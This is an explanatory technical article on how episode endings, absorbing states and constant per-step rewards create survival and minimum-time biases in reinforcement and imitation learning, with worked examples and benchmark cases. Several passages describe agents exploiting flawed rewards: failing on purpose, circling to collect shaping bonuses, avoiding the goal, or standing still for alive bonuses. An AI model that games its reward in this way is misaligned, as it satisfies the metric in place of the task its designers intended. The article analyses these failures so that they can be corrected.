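# Survival and minimum-time biases in imitation learning, and the role of absorbing states

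## What happens, for a learning agent, when an episode ends?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An agent with a survival bias prolongs its task, while one with a minimum-time bias ends it as soon as possible. Both behaviors come from the sign of the reward rather than from what the task or a demonstration calls for. The biases cause the most trouble in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert and often has to infer a reward from them. Both stem from a convention for how to account for the time after a task ends.

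### Returns and absorbing states

In one example, a robot arm must reach a block on a table. At each time step, the arm is in a state, such as its joint angles and the block's position, and takes an action, such as applying a set of voltages to its motors. It picks actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in every state. After each action, it receives a reward, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is 1 on the step when the gripper touches the block and 0 on every other step. An episode is one run from the starting position to the end.

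The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it arrives one step later. With γ = 0.9, an arm that touches the block on its third step has a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 from the start, and an arm that needs five steps has a return of about 0.66. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10.

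The formula adds up rewards over infinitely many steps, but the arm's episode stops after three. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook for the field, resolves this by treating the end of the episode as a move into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero. The arm's rewards then become 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. With discounting, the first three terms add up to 0.81, and so does the infinite series, because every later term is zero. The two sums are equal for any rewards and any discount factor below 1, so theorists can use the same formula for tasks that end and tasks that do not.

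The two descriptions agree only because the absorbing state gives zero reward. If it gave a reward of c at every step, it would add γᵀc/(1 − γ) to the return of a T-step episode. For the three-step episode, a reward of 0.1 per step would add 0.729, nearly as much as the arm receives for reaching the block. Zero is therefore a reward like any other. Whether it is attractive depends on what the agent would have received by continuing, so even a constant reward can change behaviour.

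In a learning algorithm this zero sits in one short expression. Most algorithms estimate the value of each state, V(s), which is the return that the agent can expect from state s under its current policy. The return from one state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, s′. An algorithm can therefore correct V(s) after a single step, by moving it towards a target that it computes from the reward and from its own estimate for s′. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another bootstrapping. In code the target usually looks like this:

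target = r + γ(1 − done)V(s′)

The variable "done" is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. In the middle of an episode, the target is r + γV(s′). On the last step, the bracket (1 − done) is zero, so the target is only r. For the arm, the state from which it touches the block gets the value 1, the state before that gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the starting state gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which matches the return above. The bracket also prevents a practical error. *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on fast GPU routines for these calculations, describes a storage scheme in which the entry after a final step already belongs to the next episode. Without the bracket, the algorithm would include the value of the next episode's starting state in the target for that final step.

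### Termination and truncation

A single "done" variable doesn't distinguish between termination and truncation. The arm's episode may end because the gripper touched the block or knocked it off the table. These are terminations, because the rules of the task end the episode. The episode may also end because the experimenter stops every run after 200 steps to give the arm a new starting position. This is truncation, and without the time limit the task would have continued. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain how the distinction affects value estimates in *Gymnasium*, the paper on a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning tasks. After a termination there are no more rewards to collect, so the value is zero. After a truncation the agent could have collected more rewards, so the algorithm should use its estimate of the final state's value.

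Suppose time runs out as the arm arrives one step short of the block, in a state with a value of 1. The correct target for the move that brought it there is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but an algorithm that sets "done" to 1 uses a target of 0. When the arm makes the same move in other runs with time to spare, the algorithm uses 0.9. The estimate settles between the two, depending on how often time ran out at that point.

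In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) worked through the consequences of this mix-up and argued that the right treatment depends on the aim. If the agent should do as well as possible within a fixed period, the limit is part of the task and the agent needs to see how much time remains. Their smallest example has two states, A and B. The agent can stay in A for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1, but B has no exit and every step there gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that cannot see the remaining time cannot carry out this plan, so it does best by staying in A, for a total reward of 0.

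If the agent should do well indefinitely and the time limit is only there to vary its training, the limit isn't part of the task. In this case, Pardo and colleagues keep the term γV(s′) in the target when time runs out, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. They illustrate it with a small grid that has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99, and every episode stops after three steps. A cell next to the large goal is worth 49, so a cell one move further away should be worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5. An agent that treats the time limit as a terminal state includes the 0.99 × 49 only two thirds of the time, so by the paper's formula it estimates the value at about 31. The estimate shrinks in the same way with each additional cell of distance, and the agent ends up heading for the closest goal. With bootstrapping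 at the time limit, the same algorithm learned from the same three-step episodes to go for the goal worth 50.

The effect also appears in harder tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, with proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm. When they used bootstrapping at the time limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, from training episodes of only 200 steps. When they instead showed the agent the remaining time and had it maximise its return over 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward at the very end, which would have led to a fall had the simulation continued. Each policy suits the task it was trained for. In another test, an agent had to push a cube to one target after another. This task had no terminal states, so every training episode ended in truncation. After training on episodes of 50 steps, the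 agent with bootstrapping did far better than the standard one on episodes of 1,000 steps.

Perhaps the cleanest evidence comes from experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them again later. Earlier work found that a large store can badly slow learning on a simple grid task. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, then changed only the treatment of the time limit, and the size of the store made almost no difference. Their explanation is that time-outs occur in different places as the agent's behaviour changes, so old records of where episodes "ended" go out of date. However, bootstrapping relies on a reasonable estimate of V(s′). An arm that has never come near the block has little to bootstrap from, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states.

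Programmers were slow to take up the distinction, in part because of the software. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single "done" signal after each step and left the reason for the ending in an auxiliary field that many users overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the organisation that maintains Gymnasium, reports a check of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a popular value-based algorithm) in July 2022. Only one of the four handled time limits correctly. Since version 0.26, each step returns two separate flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The program resets the task when either flag is true, but only termination removes the value of the next state:

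target = r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′)

According to Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a time limit that belongs to the task itself counts as termination rather than truncation, and the agent's observations must then include the remaining time. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line in a way that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends first. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has a reason to drive as though the race will continue.

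Newer libraries have adopted the same design. *Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026), a library that covers over 300 tasks, lists separate termination and truncation signals among its basic requirements. It also saves the final observation of each episode, since the automatic reset would otherwise leave the algorithm with no last state to bootstrap from. The underlying error still occurs, though. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a "truncation bias" in which evaluators underestimate a robot's policy because they assume that the robot would never have reached its goal after a time-out. Designers can also choose the label on purpose, as in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), which counts an expert's emergency stop as a truncation although the episode does end there.

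### Learning from demonstrations

So far, someone has written down a reward for the arm, but for many tasks it is easier to show what to do. A person might guide the arm to the block twenty times while a computer records the states and actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as trying to learn a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, called the expert.

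The most direct method is behavioural cloning, which treats the recordings as states paired with correct actions and fits a policy to them. It needs no reward and no value estimates, but its errors compound. When the arm drifts slightly from the recorded paths, it reaches a state that the expert never visited, picks a worse action there and drifts further. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, observe that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

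Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe inverse reinforcement learning as a way to find out why the expert acts in a certain way, and cloning as a way to find out how. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains an agent on that reward. Compounding error is much less of a problem because such a reward ranks whole trajectories instead of single decisions. However, many of these methods need a lot of computation because they must repeatedly solve a full reinforcement learning problem during the search.

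Ho and Ermon's own method avoids this inner loop, and it became the model for adversarial imitation learning. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's. Write D(s,a) for the probability, according to the discriminator, that a pair is the expert's. (Ho and Ermon's formulas use D for the opposite probability.) Training then alternates between two steps:

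- The agent runs its current policy, and the discriminator learns to separate the resulting pairs from the recorded ones.
- The agent updates its policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that comes from the discriminator's output and is higher for pairs that look more like the expert's.

If training succeeds, the discriminator can do no better than guess.

What the agent matches in this way is the expert's occupancy measure, a count of how often a policy π visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

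ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t. If the arm passes through three different states on its way to the block, its three state-action pairs have the weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The return is the sum of each pair's weight times its reward, which is again 0.81. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, because dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for state s gives π(a|s), so matching the expert's occupancy measure amounts to matching the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon show that their method minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of distance, between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, together with an optional term that favours randomness.

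The adversarial method was tested on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioral cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on Reacher, a task in which a simple arm must reach a target. The adversarial method also needed about as much practice in the simulator as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

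Ho and Ermon's theory assumes tasks that never end, but many of the tasks researchers apply it to do end. In an endless task, the weights of any occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for γ = 0.9. The arm's three steps account for only 2.71. The remaining 7.29 belongs to the absorbing state, and a program that discards everything after the last step never passes this part to the discriminator, although the agent's return still includes it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that many imitation algorithms give absorbing states a reward of zero, often implicitly. A designer who writes a reward by hand can choose the other rewards with that zero in mind. In adversarial imitation, the other rewards are computed from the discriminator's output, and their sign depends partly on the formula used.

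## What does a constant reward tell an agent to do?

The effect of the sign of a discriminator's output is hard to isolate because the output varies across state-action pairs and changes during training. The simplest case is a reward equal to a constant c at every step of the episode and zero afterwards. This reward contains no information about which states or actions are good, but some behaviors still earn more total reward than others because the agent can often influence how long the episode lasts.

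### The return of a constant

Over an episode of T steps, the return is

G = c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c

Multiplying by γ moves every term one place along. Subtracting γG from G therefore cancels everything except the first term of G and the last term of γG, which leaves (1 − γ)G = c − γᵀc. Dividing by 1 − γ gives

G = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an episode of 10 steps has a return of 9.6, one of 100 steps has a return of 63.4, and one that never ends has a return of 100. The 11th step adds 0.90 and the 101st adds 0.37. Each step adds less than the one before, but the amount always has the same sign as c. The agent therefore does best by making the episode as long as possible if c is positive, and by ending it as soon as possible if c is negative. If c is zero, all lengths are equally good. Below, "survival agent" means an agent with a positive constant reward, and "minimum-time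 agent" means one with a negative constant reward. Both receive zero reward after the episode ends.

If there is no other reward, only the sign of c affects which policy is best. Multiplying c by a positive number scales every return equally, so a reward of 0.001 per step has the same best policy as a reward of 1,000. Discounting makes later steps add less to the return. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an episode of 1,000 steps already has a return of 99.996, so a survival agent gains almost nothing by lasting for 2,000. Without discounting, the return is cT, and every extra step adds c.

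### Adding a constant to other rewards

In most tasks, the constant is added to rewards that vary. If the task never ends, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy from every state, so the ranking of policies does not change. At γ = 0.9, for example, a constant of 0.2 raises all returns by 2. Sutton and Barto set this result as an exercise in their textbook, and in the next exercise they ask whether it also holds for an episodic task such as running a maze. It does not, because an episode of T steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T.

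The robot arm from the previous section shows how the best policy can change. It receives a reward of 1 for touching the block on step T, and γ is 0.9. With c added to every step, its return is

G = 0.9ᵀ⁻¹ + 10c(1 − 0.9ᵀ) = 10c + 0.9ᵀ⁻¹(1 − 9c)

The arm does better the sooner it touches the block if c is below 1/9, where the last bracket is positive, but does best by never touching it if c is above 1/9, where the bracket is negative. With c = 0.1, touching the block on the third step gives 1.08 and staying away forever gives 1. With c = 0.2, a bonus one fifth the size of the goal's reward, the same two options give 1.35 and 2, so the arm does better by avoiding the block.

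For a goal worth R, the switch happens at c = R(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 when γ = 0.99 and R = 1. A smaller constant can reverse the task when the agent gives more weight to the future.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an even plainer example, a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. The best policy is to take the shortest path, but if the reward per step becomes +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal. The paper also states that adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. Endless tasks and fixed-horizon tasks meet this condition, but tasks that end on success or failure usually do not.

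Knox and colleagues are interested in the constant because of rewards that a program learns from human preferences. A person compares two short segments of behaviour of equal length and picks the better one. Under the standard model, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the segments' summed rewards. Adding c to every reward changes both sums by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. The person's choices therefore fit a reward of −1 per step exactly as well as +1 per step, and the data don't determine which one the program learns. In Knox and colleagues' episodic grid worlds, the standard model performed catastrophically unless they added a stopgap fix. They suggest that this weakness may partly explain why researchers so often force all tasks to have a fixed length.

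*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the same ambiguity and one way to remove it, which is to extend every finished episode with transitions from the absorbing state to itself, each with a reward of 0. One segment can then contain three ordinary steps while another contains two ordinary steps and one absorbing step. Adding a constant c to the ordinary rewards raises the first segment's total by 3c and the second's by 2c, so a person's choice between them provides evidence about c.

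### The reward after the end

If the absorbing state gives a reward of a at every step instead of zero, an episode of T steps with a constant reward of c has the return

G = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀa/(1 − γ)

The first term covers the episode and the second covers the endless time after it. Collecting the parts that depend on T gives

G = c/(1 − γ) − γᵀ(c − a)/(1 − γ)

The first part is now the same for every episode. The part that varies with episode length depends on c and a only through their difference, c − a. The agent has a survival bias if c is greater than a, and a minimum-time bias if c is smaller than a.

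A reward of c per step with a zero-reward absorbing state therefore ranks policies exactly as a reward of 0 per step with an absorbing state that gives −c forever. In both cases, the per-step reward minus the absorbing state's reward is c, and the two returns always differ by c/(1 − γ). The ranking is also unchanged when the other rewards vary, since subtracting c from every reward, including those of the absorbing state, shifts every return by the same constant. This holds for random outcomes too, because the expected return shifts by that constant as well.

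The table shows four combinations with a difference of 1, at γ = 0.99.

| Reward per step | Reward in the absorbing state | Return, 10 steps | Return, 100 steps | Gain from the longer episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 53.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −40.4 | 13.4 | 53.8 |
| 0 | −1 | −90.4 | −36.6 | 53.8 |
| −1 | −2 | −190.4 | −136.6 | 53.8 |

In the last row, the agent receives a penalty at every step but still does best by staying alive, because ending the episode is worse. Someone who looked only at the rewards within the episode would predict the opposite. Positive rewards act as a survival bonus and negative rewards as a time penalty only when the absorbing state gives zero reward.

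The same reasoning gives a correction for algorithms that shift rewards on purpose, such as reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, b, from every reward. This removes a large offset shared by all value estimates and speeds up learning in endless tasks, but it can change the best policy in an episodic task. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, restore the original ranking of policies by giving the terminal state a value of −b/(1 − γ) instead of zero. That value is the return from an absorbing state whose reward has also been reduced by b.

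For the arm with γ = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the terminal value is −2. Touching the block on the third step then gives 1 − 0.2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1, and each of the two earlier steps gives −0.2. The discounted return from the start is −1.19, which is 2 less than the original 0.81. If the arm needs five steps, the return also falls by 2, from 0.66 to −1.34. De Asis and colleagues found that, with this correction, centering can speed up learning in episodic tasks as well.

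The equivalence needs a discount factor below 1, because otherwise a constant reward in the absorbing state adds up to infinity. De Asis and colleagues cover the undiscounted case with a second form of their method, in which b is an offset to the values rather than to the rewards. With γ = 1, the ordinary steps keep their rewards and only the final step loses b. Every episode that ends therefore loses b once, whatever its length.

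### Episodes of uncertain length

Agents rarely know exactly how long an episode will last. One action may lead to an episode of exactly 100 steps, and another to one of either 1 or 199 steps with equal chance. Both average 100 steps, so a constant reward makes the two actions equally good, but only if rewards are not discounted.

At one unit per step and γ = 0.99, the certain episode has a discounted total of 63.4. The gamble gives either 1 or 86.5, which averages 43.7. If the unit is a reward, the survival agent should take the certain episode. If the unit is a penalty, the minimum-time agent should take the gamble, because the gamble's expected total is lower. Later steps count for less, so going from 100 steps to 199 adds only 23.1 units, while going from 100 steps to 1 removes 62.4.

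A certain episode of about 57 steps has the same discounted total as the gamble, 43.7. A minimum-time agent should therefore prefer the gamble to any certain episode of 58 steps or more, even though the gamble lasts 100 steps on average. A survival agent should prefer the certain 58 steps. The effect weakens as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, the total is 95.2 for a certain 100-step episode and 90.8 for the gamble, a difference of about 5% instead of 31%.

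The same effect appears when an episode can end by accident. If each step ends the episode with probability p, the expected return of a constant reward c is c/(1 − γ(1 − p)), because the agent reaches the next step only with probability 1 − p, which acts like additional discounting. With p = 0.01, the average length is again 100 steps, but at γ = 0.99 the expected return is only 50.3 for c = 1.

*Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) studies nearly the same choice in economics, using gambles in which the prize is fixed but the payment date is random. By the equivalence above, a minimum-time agent faces such a gamble. A reward of −1 per step followed by 0 ranks policies in the same way as a reward of 0 followed by 1 per step forever, and the latter stream is worth a fixed lump sum of 100 on the day it starts. Anyone who maximises expected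 discounted utility, as the standard economic model assumes, must prefer a random date to a certain date with the same average. In an experiment with real payments, almost all subjects violated this prediction. An agent that gambles on finishing early may therefore be following its reward correctly and still behave differently from the people who designed its task.

### Tasks with more than one exit

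A constant reward doesn't distinguish a successful exit, such as touching the block, from a failed one, such as knocking it off the table. Suppose that every step gives a reward of -1, there is no discounting, the agent can fail in 2 steps, and the goal is 10 steps away. Failing gives a total of -2 and reaching the goal gives -10, so the agent gets more reward by failing on purpose. To prevent this, the designer can add a penalty F for failing. The total for failing is then -2 - F, which is worse than -10 only if F is greater than 8. A bonus for reaching the goal works equally well, because the difference between the rewards for the two outcomes only has to exceed the total penalty for the extra steps.

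Discounting changes the numbers only a little. At γ = 0.99, the discounted step rewards sum to −9.56 over ten steps and −1.99 over two. The penalty F comes on the second step and is multiplied by 0.99, so F has to exceed about 7.6.

A failure penalty calculated from the best route may still be too low for training. Early on, the agent does not know the best route and moves more or less at random. If it would need 200 steps on average to reach the goal this way, then with a penalty of 10, failing at once gives a total reward of −12, while continuing gives an average of −200. Failing is then better under the agent's current behaviour, even though the best policy goes to the goal. An agent that learns to fail quickly also gathers little experience that could help it find the shorter route.

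A positive constant instead encourages the agent to prolong the episode. With a reward of 1 per step, the agent prefers the goal 10 steps away to the failure 2 steps away, but only because the goal takes longer to reach. In a test where these were the only two options, the agent would appear to have learned the task. If it can avoid both exits, it will. At γ = 0.99, reaching the goal would have to bring an additional reward of more than 99 to be better than continuing forever.

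In their experiments with human subjects, Knox and colleagues used a grid world that avoids both problems. An agent delivers a package, with a reward of +50 at the destination and −50 if it runs into a sheep, which also ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on a white road surface and −2 on brick. The rewards for the two endings differ by 100, so running into a sheep is better only if it avoids more than 100 in road penalties. Some cells contain a coin that gives +1 and can be collected repeatedly. On a white surface the coin exactly cancels the penalty for the move, so the agent can never gain reward by circling among the coins.

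### Shaping rewards without changing the task

If the only reward is at the goal, an untrained agent may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add small rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong in the same way as a constant reward. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a well-known case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

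Klassen reproduces the problem in a row of four states that leads to a goal with a reward of 100. Every move gives a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each move to the right. Moving right and then back left gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats these two moves long enough collects more than the goal's reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the general solution in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. The extra reward for a move from s to s′ is then

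F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four states have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move to the right still adds 3 to the reward, but a move to the left now subtracts 3. These cancel when the agent moves back and forth, leaving only the original penalty of 2.

The guarantee rests on a cancellation. Over an episode, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

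Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and the last. In an endless task with bounded potentials, discounting reduces the last one to zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy starts from the same state, so every policy loses the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this result for endless discounted tasks and added rewards that depend only on the transition, and allows for multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them.

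Episodes that end need one more condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that shaping changes the return of an N-step episode by

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Here s_N is the state in which the episode ends. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), but it can influence where and when the episode ends. In Grześ's example, an agent can step into one of two terminal states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. With shaping, the first terminal state yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the one with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

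This does not contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues. In an endless task, the agent would stay in the absorbing state and keep receiving extra rewards. At γ = 0.9, entering the first exit brings 900, but each later step brings 0.9 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −100. Discounted to the moment of entry, these penalties sum to −900, which cancels the gain exactly. A program that stops at the end of the episode counts the 900 but omits the penalties. The distortion comes from implicitly treating all rewards after the episode ends as zero, which is also what biases a constant reward.

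Grześ removes it by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. In the example, the two exits then bring 0 and 100, as they did without shaping. He had earlier proposed setting the extra reward for the final move to zero, but this only moves the problem to the potentials of the states just before the exits. The rule is needed even when there is only one exit. With a potential of 10 at that exit and γ = 0.9, shaping adds 7.3 to an episode of three steps and 5.9 to one of five steps, so the agent gains by finishing sooner. If the potential there were negative, it would gain by delaying.

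Grześ also applies the rule to time limits. A state in which one episode runs out of time gets a potential of zero for that episode and can keep its usual potential in the others. This is right when the return stops at the limit, but it would be wrong for an algorithm that bootstraps at a truncation, which Pardo and colleagues recommend. Shaping lowers the true value of every state by its potential, so the estimate that the algorithm adds for the final state is already too low by Φ(s′). The term γΦ(s′) in the extra reward makes up for this, and setting the potential to zero would remove it.

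A constant shift is a case of potential-based shaping. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds exactly c to the reward at each step. This confirms that the shift is harmless in an endless task. In an episodic task, the potential has to be zero at the end, so the final step adds c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent receives an extra 1 on every step except the last, which adds 100. The extra discounted return is 100 for every episode length, because the last step includes the discounted total of the extra reward that the agent would have collected by continuing forever.

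The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly an agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko tested a 25-by-25 grid with an ideal potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. When the agent's estimates started at 0, it soon learned to reach the goal. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. Adding a constant to the potential can correct for poor starting estimates, but the constant cannot apply to terminal states, whose potential must stay at zero. The agent can therefore greatly overvalue or undervalue moves into these states at first, and may spend its early training ending episodes wherever it can or avoiding every terminal state, including the goal.

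Shaping also cannot fix a reward that has the wrong sign. Müller and Kudenko show that the incentive to end at the goal must come from the original reward, because a valid potential cannot create it. If a task gives 1 per step and nothing extra at the goal, the best policy avoids the goal, and potential-based shaping preserves that policy.

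## How do designers of control tasks use constant rewards and endings?

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the original reward, so a designer has to choose a per-step constant that suits the rule for ending the episode. In simulated benchmark tasks, the constant and the ending rule contain much of what the designer knows about the task. An algorithm can seem to have learned to balance or walk from a very simple reward when the ending rule supplied most of the information.

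### Balancing a pole and climbing a hill

In CartPole, a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step, including the last. The episode terminates when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and a time limit truncates it at 500 steps. A pole leaning at 11° earns the same reward as an upright one, and every policy would score 500 if every episode ran for 500 steps. The agent therefore learns to balance the pole only because failing to do so ends the episode early.

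Gymnasium also offers an optional reward, named after Sutton and Barto, of 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on the step that terminates the episode. With discounting, it ranks policies exactly as the default does. An episode of T steps has a return of −γᵀ⁻¹ under the optional reward, and the default return is 1/(1 − γ) plus γ/(1 − γ) times the optional return. For 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the optional reward gives −0.37 and the default gives 100 − 99 × 0.37, or 63.4. Without discounting, the two rewards rank policies differently. Every failure then has a return of −1 under the optional reward, however late it comes, so the agent has no reason to delay a fall that it cannot prevent.

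MountainCar's constant reward has the opposite sign. A car starts in a valley and has to drive back and forth between two slopes until it has enough speed to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page lists a reward of −1 per step, termination at the flag and truncation after 200 steps. At the left end of the track, the simulator holds the car in place without ending the episode. If driving off that end terminated the episode, it might stop the penalties sooner than climbing to the flag.

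Swapping the two constants would reward the wrong behavior in both tasks. With −1 per step, the best CartPole policy drops the pole as quickly as possible, and with 1 per step, the best MountainCar policy avoids the flag.

### A bonus for staying upright

In the physics simulator MuJoCo, Hopper is a robot with one leg, Walker2d has two legs and Humanoid has a full body. Their reward at each step is a constant "alive bonus" plus a reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for using the motors. For Hopper, Gymnasium sets the bonus and the weight on forward movement to 1, and the weight on the motor penalty to 0.001.

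By default, Gymnasium terminates a Hopper episode when the robot's height or angle leaves a permitted range, which usually means that it has fallen, and truncates the episode at 1,000 steps. *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, from the MushroomRL library's version of the task, sets the minimum height at 0.7 and requires the angle to stay within 0.2 radians (about 11°). These limits rule out some behaviours that the reward would otherwise allow. For example, the episode would end before a Hopper could move forward by dragging itself along the ground.

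The ranges also have to fit the robot's body. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users to set the permitted height for each robot. Its example loads a model of ANYmal, a real four-legged robot, into a task built for a different four-legged body and sets a height range of 0.48 to 0.68. A range copied from another robot could end every episode on the first step, or fail to end an episode when the robot falls.

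Walker2d and Humanoid follow the same pattern. In the version that Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) describe in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Humanoid received a bonus of 5 per step until it fell. Standing still for 1,000 steps therefore brought 5,000 minus a small penalty for motor use, and falling forward at the end brought slightly more than 5,000. Other researchers had counted the task as solved at scores of 2,500 or 5,280. A Humanoid could pass the first threshold by standing for a little over 500 steps, and the second was 280 above the score for standing throughout. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000.

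The bonus also interfered with their training method, random search, which makes a random change to the policy's parameters, runs one episode with the change and one with its opposite, and moves the parameters towards whichever had the higher total reward. Suppose that a Hopper can either stand for 1,000 steps, earning only the bonus of 1 per step for a total of 1,000, or lunge forward for 3 per step, bonus included, and fall after 50 steps, for a total of 150. Lunging is progress towards hopping, but the search moves away from it. Without the bonus, the lunge would total 100 and standing would total 0, so the search would move towards the lunge.

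Mania and colleagues found that the survival bonuses led their search to policies that stood still for a thousand steps. They said these were probably local optima, meaning that no small change improves them. They suspected that the bonus was meant to help algorithms whose policies choose actions partly at random, since the randomness keeps the robot moving anyway. Their own policies were deterministic, so they subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. Their best Humanoid policies then averaged more than 11,500. The bonus accounts for at most 5,000 of that, so most of the score came from movement.

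### A penalty of 1 per step on real robots

Many researchers avoid MountainCar's kind of reward because it gives so little guidance. Until the car first reaches the flag, every episode scores −200, whatever the car did. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers give up on it too soon. They compared three rewards on Reacher, in which a simulated two-joint arm has to bring its fingertip to a random target:

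- A guiding reward is minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it, in episodes of 1,000 steps.
- A contact reward is 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, also for 1,000 steps.
- A minimum-time reward is −1 per step until the fingertip reaches the target with almost no speed, which ends the episode.

In the minimum-time version, only reaching the goal ends an episode. When time runs out, the arm moves to a new starting position, but the target stays where it was and the penalties continue to add up, including one for the time the reset takes. The arm therefore can't escape the penalties by running out of time. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then needs 25 steps to reach the target has a total reward of −385.

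Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents on each reward. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, and more slowly and less evenly with the minimum-time reward. Once trained, however, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it for longer. On the hard version, they even scored higher on the guiding reward than the agents trained on it.

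Part of this advantage may come from the ending rule rather than the constant reward. Only the minimum-time agents had to slow almost to a halt to finish, and agents trained on the other two rewards struggled to slow down that much. An arm trained to stop at a target is more likely to stay there.

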